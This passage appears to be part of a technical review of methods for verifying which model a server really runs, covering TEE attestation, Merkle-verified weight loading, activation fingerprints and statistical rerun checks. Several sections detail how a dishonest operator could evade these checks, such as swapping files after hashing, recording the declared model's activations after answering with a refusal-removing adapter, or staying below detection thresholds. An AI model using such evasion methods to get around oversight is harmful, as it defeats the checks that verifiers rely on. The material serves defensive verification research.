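An operator can sign a false manifest with a genuine key, so a verifier who doesn't trust the operator needs evidence about the software that wrote the manifest. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide some, because the hardware signs a statement of which software started inside it. But that statement describes the machine at launch, so it doesn't cover the weights, adapters and updates, which all arrive later.

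### What the hardware signs

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) turn a whole virtual machine into a TEE. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and stops all other software on the computer, including the operating system that the operator controls, from reading or changing it. But the operator still chooses what the virtual machine starts with, so a verifier needs to know what the operator chose.

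Measured boot provides this information. A computer starts in stages: firmware runs a bootloader, the bootloader runs the operating system's kernel, and the kernel runs the application. Each stage hashes the next one before running it, and adds the hash to a protected register. Software can't set this register to a value of its choice, only extend it:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

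Here H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order. The kernel's start-up options (its command line) count as a component, so changing one option changes the final value. A verifier who knows the approved components can repeat the calculation and compare the results.

To get proof of these measurements from a remote machine, the verifier goes through the following steps:

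1. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number that prevents the operator from replaying an old response.
2. Software inside the TEE gives the processor up to 64 bytes of its own data, usually a hash that covers the challenge and anything else the attestation should include.
3. The processor combines these bytes with the boot measurements and authenticates the result with a key that no software can read.
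4. A separate Intel component checks this report and signs it, which produces a "quote".
5. The verifier checks the quote's signature against Intel's certificates, its measurements against the approved values, and its 64 bytes against the challenge.

The 64 bytes can include a hash of a model that arrived after boot. But the processor signs the bytes without checking their contents, so the verifier can rely on the hash only after examining the measured software that calculated it.

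Large models run on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and an AI developer, describes two ways to bring GPUs inside the protected boundary. Some GPUs have their own TEE features, which encrypt traffic with the processor, disable debugging functions and sign a report on the GPU's state. An operator can instead attach an ordinary GPU to the processor's TEE and block other software from using that GPU. According to the guide, this second protection is incomplete because data travels to the GPU unencrypted.

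NVIDIA's H100 GPU has its own TEE features. It establishes encryption keys with the processor's TEE and supplies a signed report on its firmware and settings. PAL\*M, the system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, adds this report to the evidence for every operation that uses the GPU. An operator who substituted an ordinary GPU could not produce this report. The encryption keys also tie all later calculations to the GPU that produced the report.

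### Why a launch measurement doesn't identify the model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program inside the TEE be a general-purpose loader with no model built in. The same program can then serve many models, and everyone involved can read its source code without learning the developer's secrets. But two servers can have identical boot measurements while one runs an approved model and the other runs a version with its refusals removed.

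An operator can connect the model to the attestation in advance by having measured boot cover the expected hash of the weights and code that rejects any other weights. Tinfoil, a company that sells access to models running in TEEs, uses this method. Alternatively, the measured software can hash the weights after loading them and include the result in a later quote, as PAL\*M does.

### How Modelwrap checks weights as they load

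Tinfoil (2026) describes Modelwrap, an open-source tool that relies on a Merkle tree. To build the tree, software divides the data into small blocks and hashes each one. It then groups the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats until a single hash, the root, remains. Any change to the data changes the root, but checking one block requires only the few hashes between that block and the root.

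Modelwrap splits a 140 GB model into about 34.2 million blocks of 4 KB. Each hash is 32 bytes, so 128 fit in a block. The hashes of the model's blocks fill about 267,000 blocks, the hashes of those fill 2,087, and the next levels have 17 blocks and then one, whose hash is the root. To check any 4 KB block of the model, the computer calculates five hashes instead of rereading all 140 GB. The four extra levels take up 1.1 GB, or 0.8 per cent of the model's size, which matches the storage overhead that Tinfoil measured.

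Modelwrap works in three stages:

1. **Build.** The tool downloads a specified revision of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files against the published checksums, packs them into a read-only disk image and calculates the root. Anyone can repeat this for a public model and should get the same root. It took 4 minutes and 5 seconds for a 183 GB model, and 13 minutes and 25 seconds for a 554 GB version of Kimi K2.
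2. **Boot.** The operator puts the root in the kernel's command line. Measured boot covers the command line, so the attestation commits the machine to particular weights before it has read any of them.
3. **Load.** A part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks every block that the serving engine reads from the image. If a block doesn't match the root, the engine gets a read error instead of the data.

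vLLM needs no changes, because the checks happen below it. The image includes the model's configuration files, so the root covers those too. A company with a private model can build the image itself and publish only the root. Customers can then confirm that they get the same model each time, but not which model it is or where it came from.

According to Tinfoil, loading takes about 80 per cent longer when none of the files are already in memory. Tinfoil expects improvements in Linux 6.19 to make these reads roughly 35 per cent faster. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity has no more reads to check, so the model runs at full speed.

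It also means that dm-verity can't detect later changes to the weights. The table shows how Modelwrap would perform on the hypothetical day on a vLLM server described earlier, with "identified" and "missed" meaning the same as before.

| Change | What the attested root shows |
|---|---|
| Base model loads | Identified |
| Adapter arrives on request | Identified as available if its files are in the image, otherwise missed |
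| Adapter replaced | Impossible within the read-only image, missed if the new files are elsewhere |
| Merged checkpoint | Identified if it has its own image and a new boot, missed if the engine reads it from an ordinary disk |
| Weights updated in memory | Missed |
| Steering vector | Missed |

Tinfoil's post says that a matching root proves the enclave is running exactly those weights. That is true only if the rest of the measured software rules out everything in the table's last five rows. The engine has to read models only from the protected image, with no adapter resolvers, update endpoints or steering plug-ins. It also has to actually read the weights, which vLLM doesn't do when an operator starts it with placeholder weights. A verifier therefore has to check the launch settings and code as well as comparing the root.

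### The gap between checking a file and using it

Modelwrap checks each block as the engine reads it because someone could replace a file between an earlier check and the read. Security researchers call this weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

The November 2026 study by Li and colleagues measured how the gap can affect a model. Their TDX service runs Qwen3-0.6B with a private adapter that extracts hotel and restaurant details from conversations. A cloud company owns the machine, another party owns the adapter, and clients send the conversations. Neither the adapter's owner nor the clients trust the cloud company.

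Before releasing anything, the owner and the client each get a quote from the service. The quote's 64 bytes are a hash of seven items, including the challenge, the boot log and the encrypted connection's public key. Including that key stops an attacker from forwarding a genuine quote while a different machine receives the secrets. If the quote passes, the owner sends the key that decrypts the adapter, and the client sends a conversation.

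The service started normally three times, and both parties accepted it. It then started once with a modified program that kept its old name, and once with altered boot settings. The boot measurements revealed both changes before either party sent a secret.

To test the gap, Li and colleagues compared two loaders that make the same hash check. One then gives the file's path to the inference software, which opens the file again, while the other passes on the checked bytes from memory. When the files were unaltered, the two loaders produced identical outputs in all 180 comparisons.

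The researchers then swapped the base model's weights file after the check. All 180 outputs changed with the loader that opened the file by path, and none changed with the loader that used the verified bytes. When they swapped the file before the check instead, both loaders rejected it every time. The hash check therefore worked, but a load-event log based on it would have listed the approved hash for all 180 altered outputs.

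A read-only disk image also worked. In a separate test, all 24 attempts to write to one failed, and the two loaders gave the same outputs in 144 comparisons. A read-only image suits a server with a fixed set of models. A server that fetches adapters while it runs needs a loader that uses the verified bytes every time it loads one. vLLM rereads an adapter's files after dropping it from memory, so each reload would otherwise reopen the gap.

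### Proving that the adapter had an effect

Li and colleagues also tested whether the adapter changed the model's answers. They ran 48 requests three times each in three conditions: with the adapter on, with it off, and with it loaded but its scale set to zero.

| Comparison | Result in 144 pairs |
|---|---|
| Adapter on and adapter off | All different |
| Adapter on and scale set to zero | All different |
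| Adapter off and scale set to zero | All identical |

In the zero-scale condition, an attestation that covered only the adapter file would be correct but misleading. The finished service avoids this problem because its code has no command to switch the adapter off or change its scale. The test version had such commands, so its boot measurements were different and it needed separate approval.

These results are clear partly because the adapter was trained to answer in a strict format that the base model doesn't normally use. An adapter that acts only on rare inputs could leave all 144 outputs unchanged and still matter, so a comparison like this can show that an adapter has an effect but can't rule one out when the outputs match.

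Protection had no measurable effect on quality. On 400 conversations, the protected service produced the same tokens as the same model called directly. Both got 60 per cent of the conversations completely right. A higher-precision version on a GPU got 62 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The service added 0.94 per cent to the time per request, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.64 to 1.26 per cent. The increase ranged from 0.48 per cent for the longest requests to 2.22 per cent for the shortest. Both sides of this comparison ran inside TDX, so the figure excludes the overhead of TDX itself. Setting up a connection took about 0.14 seconds, roughly half of it for attestation.

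The study covers one fixed adapter on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, running on a processor without a GPU. Li and colleagues leave switching between adapters and updating them to future work, and their service blocks loading a second adapter over the first. The cloud company's version of TDX was out of date, so its attestation quotes failed a strict policy, and the experiments used a policy that accepted them. An overseer would need to decide beforehand whether to accept such quotes.

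The client knows that an answer came from the approved service because the encrypted connection ends inside the TEE. But the quote contains no hash of the prompt or the answer, so the client can't use it later to prove to a regulator what the service said.

### What PAL\*M's records identify

For fine-tuning, quantization and similar changes to a model, Chantasantitam and colleagues define the claim that PAL\*M attests as

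M_opt = Opt(M, M_tok, T, [M_adp, D_opt])

M is the original model, M_tok its tokenizer and T the training settings. Opt is the type of change, such as fine-tuning, and M_opt is the resulting model. The items in square brackets, an existing adapter and a dataset, are optional. The evidence includes a hash of every item and a hash identifying the type of change.

The claim for a single answer is simpler:

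r = M(M_tok(q))

Here q is the question and r the response, and the evidence again includes a hash of each item. Suppose a server holds one set of base weights and applies adapters on a separate path, as vLLM does. It answers the same question twice, once with the base model alone and once with an adapter that removes refusals. If M means the base weights, the two records look like this:

| Field | Base model alone | Base model plus adapter |
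|---|---|---|
| Question | `2b97...c8a1` | `2b97...c8a1` |
| Model | `9f2c...e41b` | `9f2c...e41b` |
| Tokenizer | `3e08...96dd` | `3e08...96dd` |
| Response | `90e5...61fd` | `c41a...8b27` |

Only the responses differ, and the same model can also give different responses if the engine chooses tokens at random. The definition therefore doesn't identify an adapter applied at runtime. Strictly, the second record is false, because the base model alone did not produce that response.

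The definition does work if the operator merges the adapter into the weights before hashing them. The hash of M then changes, and a verifier can look for a fine-tuning record in which M_opt has the same hash. A match links the answer to the original model and the training data. For adapters on a separate path, the measuring program would also have to hash the adapter, its configuration and its scale. That requires new software but no new hardware, since PAL\*M's measuring program is an ordinary part of the virtual machine.

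The next table shows the overhead. The times are for Llama-3.1-8B, with TDX on in both columns, and the last column covers all the models tested.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | PAL\*M's share of the total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 268.3 minutes | 268.8 minutes | 0.1–2.3% |
| Quantization | 773.8 seconds | 812.9 seconds | 4.8% |
| Single inference | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 46–66% |
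| Session of 50 prompts | 227.0 seconds | 256.2 seconds | 4–11% |

The share for a single inference understates the delay because it is a share of the total time, which includes the delay. With PAL\*M, a single Llama inference took three times as long. Most of the added time went to hashing the weights, and producing the hardware signatures took less than a second.

### Signing every answer cheaply

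Hashing the weights once and reusing the result removes most of this overhead. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that does this. It is meant for people who want to run a model on their combined private data, such as two banks comparing lists of suspicious accounts. At start-up, the system hashes the base model together with its adapter, which PAL\*M's definition does not include. This took about a minute for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For every answer, the system signs a hash that covers the system prompt, the inputs, the model hash from start-up and the output.

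The system also uses a single hardware quote instead of requesting a new one each time. The software creates a signing key inside the TEE, and the quote attests that the key belongs to the measured software. The software then signs its answers with that key. In tests where several parties combined their data, this method took 0.4 to 0.6 milliseconds per party, compared with 6 to 11 milliseconds when the hardware signed each item.

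A Merkle tree lets one hardware quote cover many answers. The software hashes each answer's record, builds a tree from the hashes and gets one quote for the root. With 1,024 answers, each customer needs the quote and ten other hashes, which take up 320 bytes, to confirm that their answer is in the tree. Adding a random number to each record stops customers from guessing what the others asked from these hashes.

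A model hash taken only at startup doesn't reflect later changes to the weights. On the invented day, a trainer changes the weights in memory at 15:20. With this design, the server's answers at 15:45 would still refer to the hash from the last start, and every signature would be valid. Duddu and He don't describe a way to change the weights of a running model, so the problem may not arise in their system, but it would in a serving engine that accepts weight updates.

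In their system, the text the user reads may not be the first model's output. A second model checks each answer for private information, and a third rewrites the answers that fail. The system signs a separate record for each step. If it signed only the first model's output, the hash wouldn't match a rewritten answer.

### What an attested answer requires

These designs cover different parts of the problem, and an attestation of the effective model needs all of them. The table shows what a dishonest operator could do if one were missing.

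| Requirement | What an operator could do without it |
|---|---|
| Measured code | Run an engine that signs the approved manifest whatever model it uses |
| Verified components | Replace a file between the check and the load |
| Closed or logged update interfaces | Change the model after the software has hashed it |
| Signature over manifest, prompt and output | Present a genuine quote alongside an answer from another model |

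The **measured code** must include the engine, its plug-ins and its launch settings. If the engine accepts plug-ins from a writable folder, approving the engine's hash means accepting any code someone puts there. A matching measurement shows only that the code is the version the verifier expected, so someone must also establish what that version does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend publishing the source code and making the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles it gets an identical program. If that isn't possible, specialists can compare the compiled program with the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise keeping third-party code to a minimum, which is hard with a general-purpose serving engine.

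**Verified components** means that the engine uses the same bytes that the software hashed for the base weights and every adapter, configuration file and patch. The hashes in the manifest have to come from this check, or the signed manifest could describe files that the engine never used.

**Closing the update interfaces** is the simpler way to keep a manifest accurate. On vLLM, the measured settings would leave development mode and runtime adapter loading off, and list no plug-ins that can change activations. The operator must also have no other access to the running system. Li and colleagues removed the console and the cloud company's management software, ran the model under an account with few privileges, and blocked programs from inspecting one another.

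A server that needs updates can log them instead. At each change, the measured code writes a new manifest and extends a protected register with the manifest's hash, just as measured boot does for each component. TDX has registers that software can extend after boot. The operator could later delete the manifest but couldn't return the register to its old value without restarting the TEE. The register value in the next quote would then differ from the one a verifier computed by replaying the remaining manifests.

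The signature has to cover the whole request record, including the manifest's hash. It should also cover a challenge, because an operator could otherwise run a prompt many times and show an inspector only the best answer. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers publish challenges that expire, which limits the time for such reruns, and ask for evidence about whole sessions instead of single answers.

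With this setup, the verifier checks the quote once and the signature on each answer. No one has to rerun the model, although a verifier could do that inside a TEE. The result still depends on the measured code being correct. If a bug makes the engine apply the wrong adapter but list the right one, the hardware will attest to an incorrect manifest.

### Servers with many GPUs

The studies by Li, Chantasantitam and Duddu used at most one GPU, while the largest models need many. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the connections between GPUs out of their guide. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt those connections. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the effect by running the same work on a machine with eight of these GPUs, with the protection on and off.

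For a 229-billion-parameter model, protection reduced throughput by about 1.5 per cent on four GPUs and 3 per cent on eight. With eight, more GPUs share each calculation, so more encrypted data passes between them. The loss was larger for short answers, at about 14 per cent for answers of 256 tokens and 1 per cent for answers of 2,048. These figures are for a version of SGLang adapted to the protected mode. With the standard version, throughput fell by 34 to 39 per cent for a smaller model on one GPU, because the GPU had to wait for each token to travel back through the encrypted link.

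Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of attestation or start-up. An eight-GPU server needs a quote from the processor and a report from each GPU. The 48-machine cluster used to test vLLM's fast weight transfers would need 48 quotes and 384 GPU reports, and the verifier would have to confirm that all the machines generating answers were using the same manifest. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave to future work the similar problem of proving a training run across several machines.

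A TEE's protections also limit what an overseer can inspect. NVIDIA disables detailed profiling of protected GPUs because it could leak data, and an outsider can't take a snapshot of the TEE's memory. An overseer who wants hashes of the weights at random times, as Shavit proposed, must have that function built into the measured software beforehand.

### Frequent changes of adapters and weights

Moving data from ordinary memory to a GPU is much slower with protection on. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 GB per second with it and 51.6 GB per second without it. The slowdown hardly matters for a model that loads once, but it can matter more on some servers because they change adapters constantly.

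A rank-16 adapter covering every layer of a Llama-type 70-billion-parameter model is about 414 MB. Sending it to a GPU would take 0.12 seconds with protection and 0.008 seconds without. Hashing it at the speed PAL\*M achieved would take about 0.75 seconds, longer than even the protected transfer. The server can avoid repeating the check by keeping the verified copy in the TEE's ordinary memory, where the operator can't alter it, and copying it to the GPU whenever a request needs it. It would have to hash the adapter again only if it dropped that copy and reread the files.

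Runtime weight updates are harder because the fastest methods for vLLM and SGLang write new weights directly into the memory of GPUs on other machines, which NVIDIA's protected mode blocks. The data has to go through the processors at both ends instead and cross the slow encrypted link each time. A future standard for attaching devices to TEEs could allow direct transfers again, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid used don't support it yet.

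Sparse patches suit these limits better. A 1.4 GB patch for a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 0.4 seconds to reach a GPU and 2.5 seconds to hash, compared with more than four minutes to hash all 140 GB of weights. The server may not need to hash the full weights. If the measured code starts from verified weights and accepts only patches that it has hashed and logged, the starting hash and the 40 patch hashes identify the model after 40 updates. An occasional hash of the assembled weights would still help catch bugs in the code that applies the patches.

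### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers with physical access to servers have successfully attacked current TEEs. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of what their products protect against, which leaves physical security to whoever runs the data centre. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from their security analysis.

That exclusion is reasonable for a customer who worries about a careless or mildly dishonest cloud company, because the company would have to tamper with its own machines and hide the tampering from its staff. It is much less reasonable for a treaty, since the government being checked may control the building. An operator who extracted an attestation key could sign quotes for software that never ran.

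Ansari argues that no hardware can resist every attack, so treaty verification should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do with their equipment. Inspectors would then have to examine the machines in person as well as check quotes remotely. Both sides would also have to trust Intel and NVIDIA, because anyone with those companies' signing keys could produce a valid attestation for any model.

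## Checking outputs by recomputation and cryptographic proof

Attestation depends on trusting the hardware and the measured code, so a verifier may also want to check the outputs directly. In a recomputation check, the verifier picks a past request at random, rebuilds the effective model that the operator declared for it, reruns the request and compares the results. With a cryptographic proof, the verifier does not need to rerun the request, because the operator supplies mathematical evidence that the declared model produced the output.

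The verifier rebuilds the model from the manifest and runs it on the saved tokens of the prompt and answer. If the weights changed partway through the answer, the verifier runs each stretch of tokens on the version of the weights the server used for it, and handles the key-value cache the same way the server did.

### Why honest reruns differ

Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (Balusamy and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of adding 10³⁰, −10³⁰ and 1. Adding from left to right gives 1. If the computer adds the last two numbers first, the 1 is lost to rounding and the sum is 0.

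A GPU divides long sums among many groups of threads. How it divides them can depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the model and the number of requests in the batch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and gave 80 different answers.

Adapters can also make outputs vary between runs. To multiply activations by the small matrix A, vLLM splits each sum into parts and adds the partial results in whatever order they finish. Balusamy and Mohan ran three small models with adapters, repeating each prompt ten times. The text changed in 17.3 per cent of comparisons on mathematics problems and 15.0 per cent on programming tasks. In one problem, a difference of about 0.0000001 in one number changed how it rounded in BF16, and the model's final answer changed from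 7 to 8.

The replacement code adds the parts in a fixed order. It removed all variation between repeats and made requests only 1.7 per cent slower. But changing the batch size from 1 to 16, 32 or 64 still changed 39 per cent of the outputs.

vLLM's weight-update example uses a batch-invariant mode designed to prevent this. If the operator uses that mode and the verifier has the same hardware and software, the verifier can require identical results. Otherwise, the verifier needs a statistical test that tolerates the differences that occur even when the operator is honest.

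### How DiFR compares tokens

Karvonen and colleagues' main test, Token-DiFR, takes advantage of how vLLM chooses tokens. The engine adds a random number to each possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can generate them again. The test works as follows:

1. The operator answers a request and keeps the tokens, the seed and the generation settings.
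2. The verifier puts the prompt and finished answer through the declared model in one forward pass, which gives scores for every position at once. This is often three to five times faster than generating the answer.
3. At each position, the verifier adds the same random numbers and finds the token with the highest total.
4. If the operator's token is the same, the position scores zero. If not, its score is the gap between the two tokens' totals, up to a maximum.
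5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

Suppose the verifier gets these numbers at one position, with the temperature set to 1:

| Possible token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| grey | 4.6 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| clear | 3.0 | −0.3 | 2.7 |

At a position where the verifier would have chosen "blue", "grey" in the operator's answer scores 0.1, which rounding could explain, but "clear" scores 2.5, which rounding is unlikely to explain. In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly.

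Karvonen and colleagues report AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. Here it equals the probability that a random batch of tokens from an altered model scores higher than a random batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested.

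| Output tokens | Weights quantized to 4 bits | Cache quantized to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.867 | 0.695 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens. But a high AUC doesn't guarantee few false alarms. The AUC at 300 tokens falls to 0.977 when the calculation includes only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent.

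The test requires the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a closed model. The verifier must also know the operator's code for choosing tokens. The user or verifier should set the seed, because an operator who picks it afterwards could try many seeds and keep the one that best fits an answer from another model.

At a temperature of zero, the engine adds no random numbers, so no seed is needed. Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to test five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the three with the highest scores were using an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that something differs from the declared set-up, but not whether it is the weights or the prompt. A dishonest operator could also use the declared model only for requests at temperature zero.

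### Checks based on activations

An altered model often chooses the same token as the original, and the verifier can't detect the change from a matching token. The activations may still differ, so in several methods the operator records them.

Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, uses a shared random matrix to compress each token's activations into a few numbers. The verifier does the same and measures the distance between the two results. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999.

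*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that records the 128 largest activations in the final layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. The method packs their positions and values into 258 bytes, and the verifier recomputes the activations and compares them with this record. BF16 stores each number as an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents disagree, or if the mantissas differ too much.

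Honest runs on different GPUs and attention software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a short instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a reasoning model with the help of computers its developers didn't control. Validators checked random batches up to 100 times faster than the computers had generated them, and penalised computers whose batches failed.

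**Committed feature traces** use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, most of them zero. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes a design in which the operator records the 32 strongest features for each token at one layer. The operator arranges these in a Merkle tree and publishes its root with the answer. The verifier chooses which positions to inspect only after the root is published, so the operator can't wait for a check before deciding which model's features to record. The verifier then compares the features at those positions with reference features from 96 published test prompts.

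Recording the features added at most 2.1 per cent to processing time for batches of 32 requests, but 18.5 per cent for single requests. The method needs a suitable autoencoder for each model, and Liu tested it on models with up to 9 billion parameters.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers. The operator stores the activations at every boundary between blocks and sends their hashes to the client. The client later chooses some blocks at random. A TEE on the operator's premises loads each chosen block, recomputes its output from its stored input and compares the result with the stored output. The method suits closed models because the client never sees the weights.

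The stored activations can take up a lot of space. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so dividing it into blocks of four layers gives nine boundaries. At 4,096 numbers per boundary and four bytes per number, each token needs 147 KB. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would need about 295 terabytes, so an operator would have to delete most of the data quickly or store fewer boundaries and recompute the rest.

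| Method | What the operator must do | What the verifier needs | Data for a 2,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Use an agreed seed and disclose the token-choosing code | Weights and tokens | Only the tokens, seed and settings |
| TOPLOC | Record the largest final-layer activations | Weights and tokens | 16 KB |
| Committed feature traces | Run the autoencoder and publish a root before the check | Reference features | 224 bytes sent |
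| AFTUNE | Hash and store boundary activations, and provide a TEE | Trusted hash of the weights | 295 MB stored |

### Recording one model while using another

An operator could defeat the activation checks without imitating the declared model. The operator could generate an answer with an undeclared adapter, then run the finished text through the declared model once and record those activations. The recorded activations would match the verifier's recomputation because the declared model did produce them for that text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such fingerprints show that the declared model could have processed the text, but don't show that it generated the text.

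Liu considers a similar trick, in which the operator answers with a cheaper model and runs the declared one only to record its features. This took 97 per cent as long as honest service, so an operator trying to save money would gain almost nothing. But an operator who wants to hide an adapter that removes refusals has a different motive, and might readily accept the extra pass through the declared model. At the speeds Karvonen and colleagues give, that pass would take roughly a fifth to a third as long as generating the answer.

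Token-DiFR is harder to fool this way because it tests the choice of tokens. With AFTUNE, the TEE would also need to check that the final scores and the seed lead to the tokens the user received.

### Would a small adapter or a weak steering vector show up?

None of these methods has a published detection rate for a small undeclared adapter on the declared model, or for a weak steering vector.

Karvonen and colleagues tested quantization, wrong seeds, changed generation settings and simulated bugs. Ong and colleagues tested different models, prompts and number formats. They warn that slight fine-tuning updates are "significantly harder" to detect. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes another check and lists malicious fine-tuning among the threats, but it tests altered weights by adding random noise to deep layers. Training changes weights in a particular direction, so detecting noise is weak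 evidence that the method would detect an adapter.

The method caught every LoRA adapter that Liu tested, but these adapters were trained to disguise a substitute model by making its features resemble those of the declared model. Most of the substitutes were smaller models. The closest substitute was the instruction-tuned version of the declared Gemma model, and it scored far above the threshold. Instruction tuning is a much larger change than many adapters make, so this result doesn't show whether the method would catch a small one.

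Some evidence suggests that adapters leave a trace in a model's activations. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports training two LoRA versions of a model on unrelated random data, then training a simple classifier to tell their activations apart. The classifier achieved an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00 in five model architectures. However, it had learned from examples of both versions, and a verifier has no examples from an adapter that the operator is hiding.

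Jin and colleagues provide the closest evidence on weak steering. They calculated attacks that alter a model's output through small changes to its activations, and compared these changes with ordinary rounding errors. In BF16, many of the changes were about as small as the errors, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and every attack could be distinguished from them. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32-bit precision for checking inference, which doubles the memory a BF16 model needs.

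They add that an operator would rarely have time to calculate such a change while a user waits. This time limit constrains steering less, because an operator can prepare a steering vector in advance. A fixed vector that works on many prompts might have to be larger, and therefore easier to detect, but nobody has measured how much larger.

These methods miss some changes because of how they are designed. Liu's method records layer 14 of Qwen3-1.7B, so a steering vector added at layer 20 does not change the features recorded for a given text. Rerunning ordinary requests also reveals little about an adapter that takes effect only on a rare trigger.

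The choice of threshold can also let an adapter go undetected. Karvonen and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the amount of variation caused by quantizing the cache to 8 bits or raising the temperature to 1.1. Any adapter with a smaller effect on the scores would then pass. If the operator has declared one adapter, the random variation that Balusamy and Mohan found may force the verifier to set a looser threshold, which would make a second, undeclared adapter easier to hide.

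### How many requests to check

Suppose 1 per cent of requests use an undeclared model, and a verifier checks 300 requests at random. The chance of drawing at least one altered request is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

This equals the chance of catching the operator only if the test detects every altered request it checks. If it detects a share *d* of them, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.01*d*)³⁰⁰.

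| Altered requests recognised | Chance of catching one in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 3% | About 30,000 |

AFTUNE shows how much sampling limits detection. If a steering vector affects one of eight blocks and the client checks one random block per request, the client has a 12.5 per cent chance of choosing that block. If the operator steers only 1 per cent of requests, 300 checks would catch the operator 31 per cent of the time, even with a perfect test of the block.

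False alarms accumulate in the same way. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per request, an honest operator would have a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. The rate would have to fall to about 1 in 5,800 to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. A verifier can instead treat a failed check as a reason to investigate, and rerun the request on hardware and batch settings closer to the operator's.

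The verifier should score each request separately. If 1 per cent of requests are altered, averaging over all tokens makes the difference from an honest average 100 times smaller. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tokens, so detecting that difference would take about 10,000 times as many tokens. But a single short answer may not contain the 300 tokens that Token-DiFR needs to detect even 4-bit quantization.

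The verifier must also sample from all requests, and the operator must commit to the records before learning which ones the verifier will choose. If the operator uses an undeclared model for only one customer, a random sample of other customers' requests will never include that model's outputs.

### An experiment to measure sensitivity

The missing measurement is the share of altered requests that each test recognises. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a study of tampering with quantized model files, uses a helpful term, the detection floor: the smallest amount of tampering that a verifier can still distinguish from honest variation. It also finds that an attacker has more room to hide when the verifier must accept files produced in a wider range of computing environments. A similar experiment for inference could work like this:

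1. **Choose the models.** Use one ordinary model, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one with more numerical variation, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B. Include a version of each with a declared adapter.
2. **Record honest variation.** Run the declared models on several types of GPU and at several batch sizes, with and without fixed-order addition for adapters. Set each test's threshold from these runs before trying any alterations.
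3. **Add undeclared changes.** Train adapters of rank 1, 4 and 16 to remove refusals, alter one fact, or respond to a trigger. Run each at full scale, then at a half, a quarter, a tenth and zero. Add steering vectors at early, middle and late layers, also at several strengths.
4. **Measure the effect on behaviour.** Record refusal rates or the accuracy of the altered fact. Also use two measures from Aharon and colleagues' audit of adapters: how often the altered and original models have the same most likely next token, and how far apart their probabilities are.
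5. **Measure detection.** Report the share of individual requests recognised after 100, 300 and 1,000 tokens, at a fixed false-alarm rate. Repeat the activation tests with an operator who records the declared model's activations after generating the answer.

The test should detect a change before the change is large enough to be dangerous. If an adapter that removes refusals works at a quarter of its full scale but the test detects it only at half, an operator can run it undetected between those two scales.

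To show with 95 per cent confidence that a test recognises at least 99 per cent of altered requests, the experiment would need the test to catch 299 out of 299. To support a false-alarm rate of 1 in 5,800, it would need about 17,500 honest requests with no alarms. The experiment should also include batch-invariant runs on identical hardware, where honest variation should disappear and the floor could be very low.

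### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator convince a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. For inference, the operator first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without disclosing them. After answering a request, the operator produces a proof that weights matching the commitment give that answer for that request. The verifier can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights.

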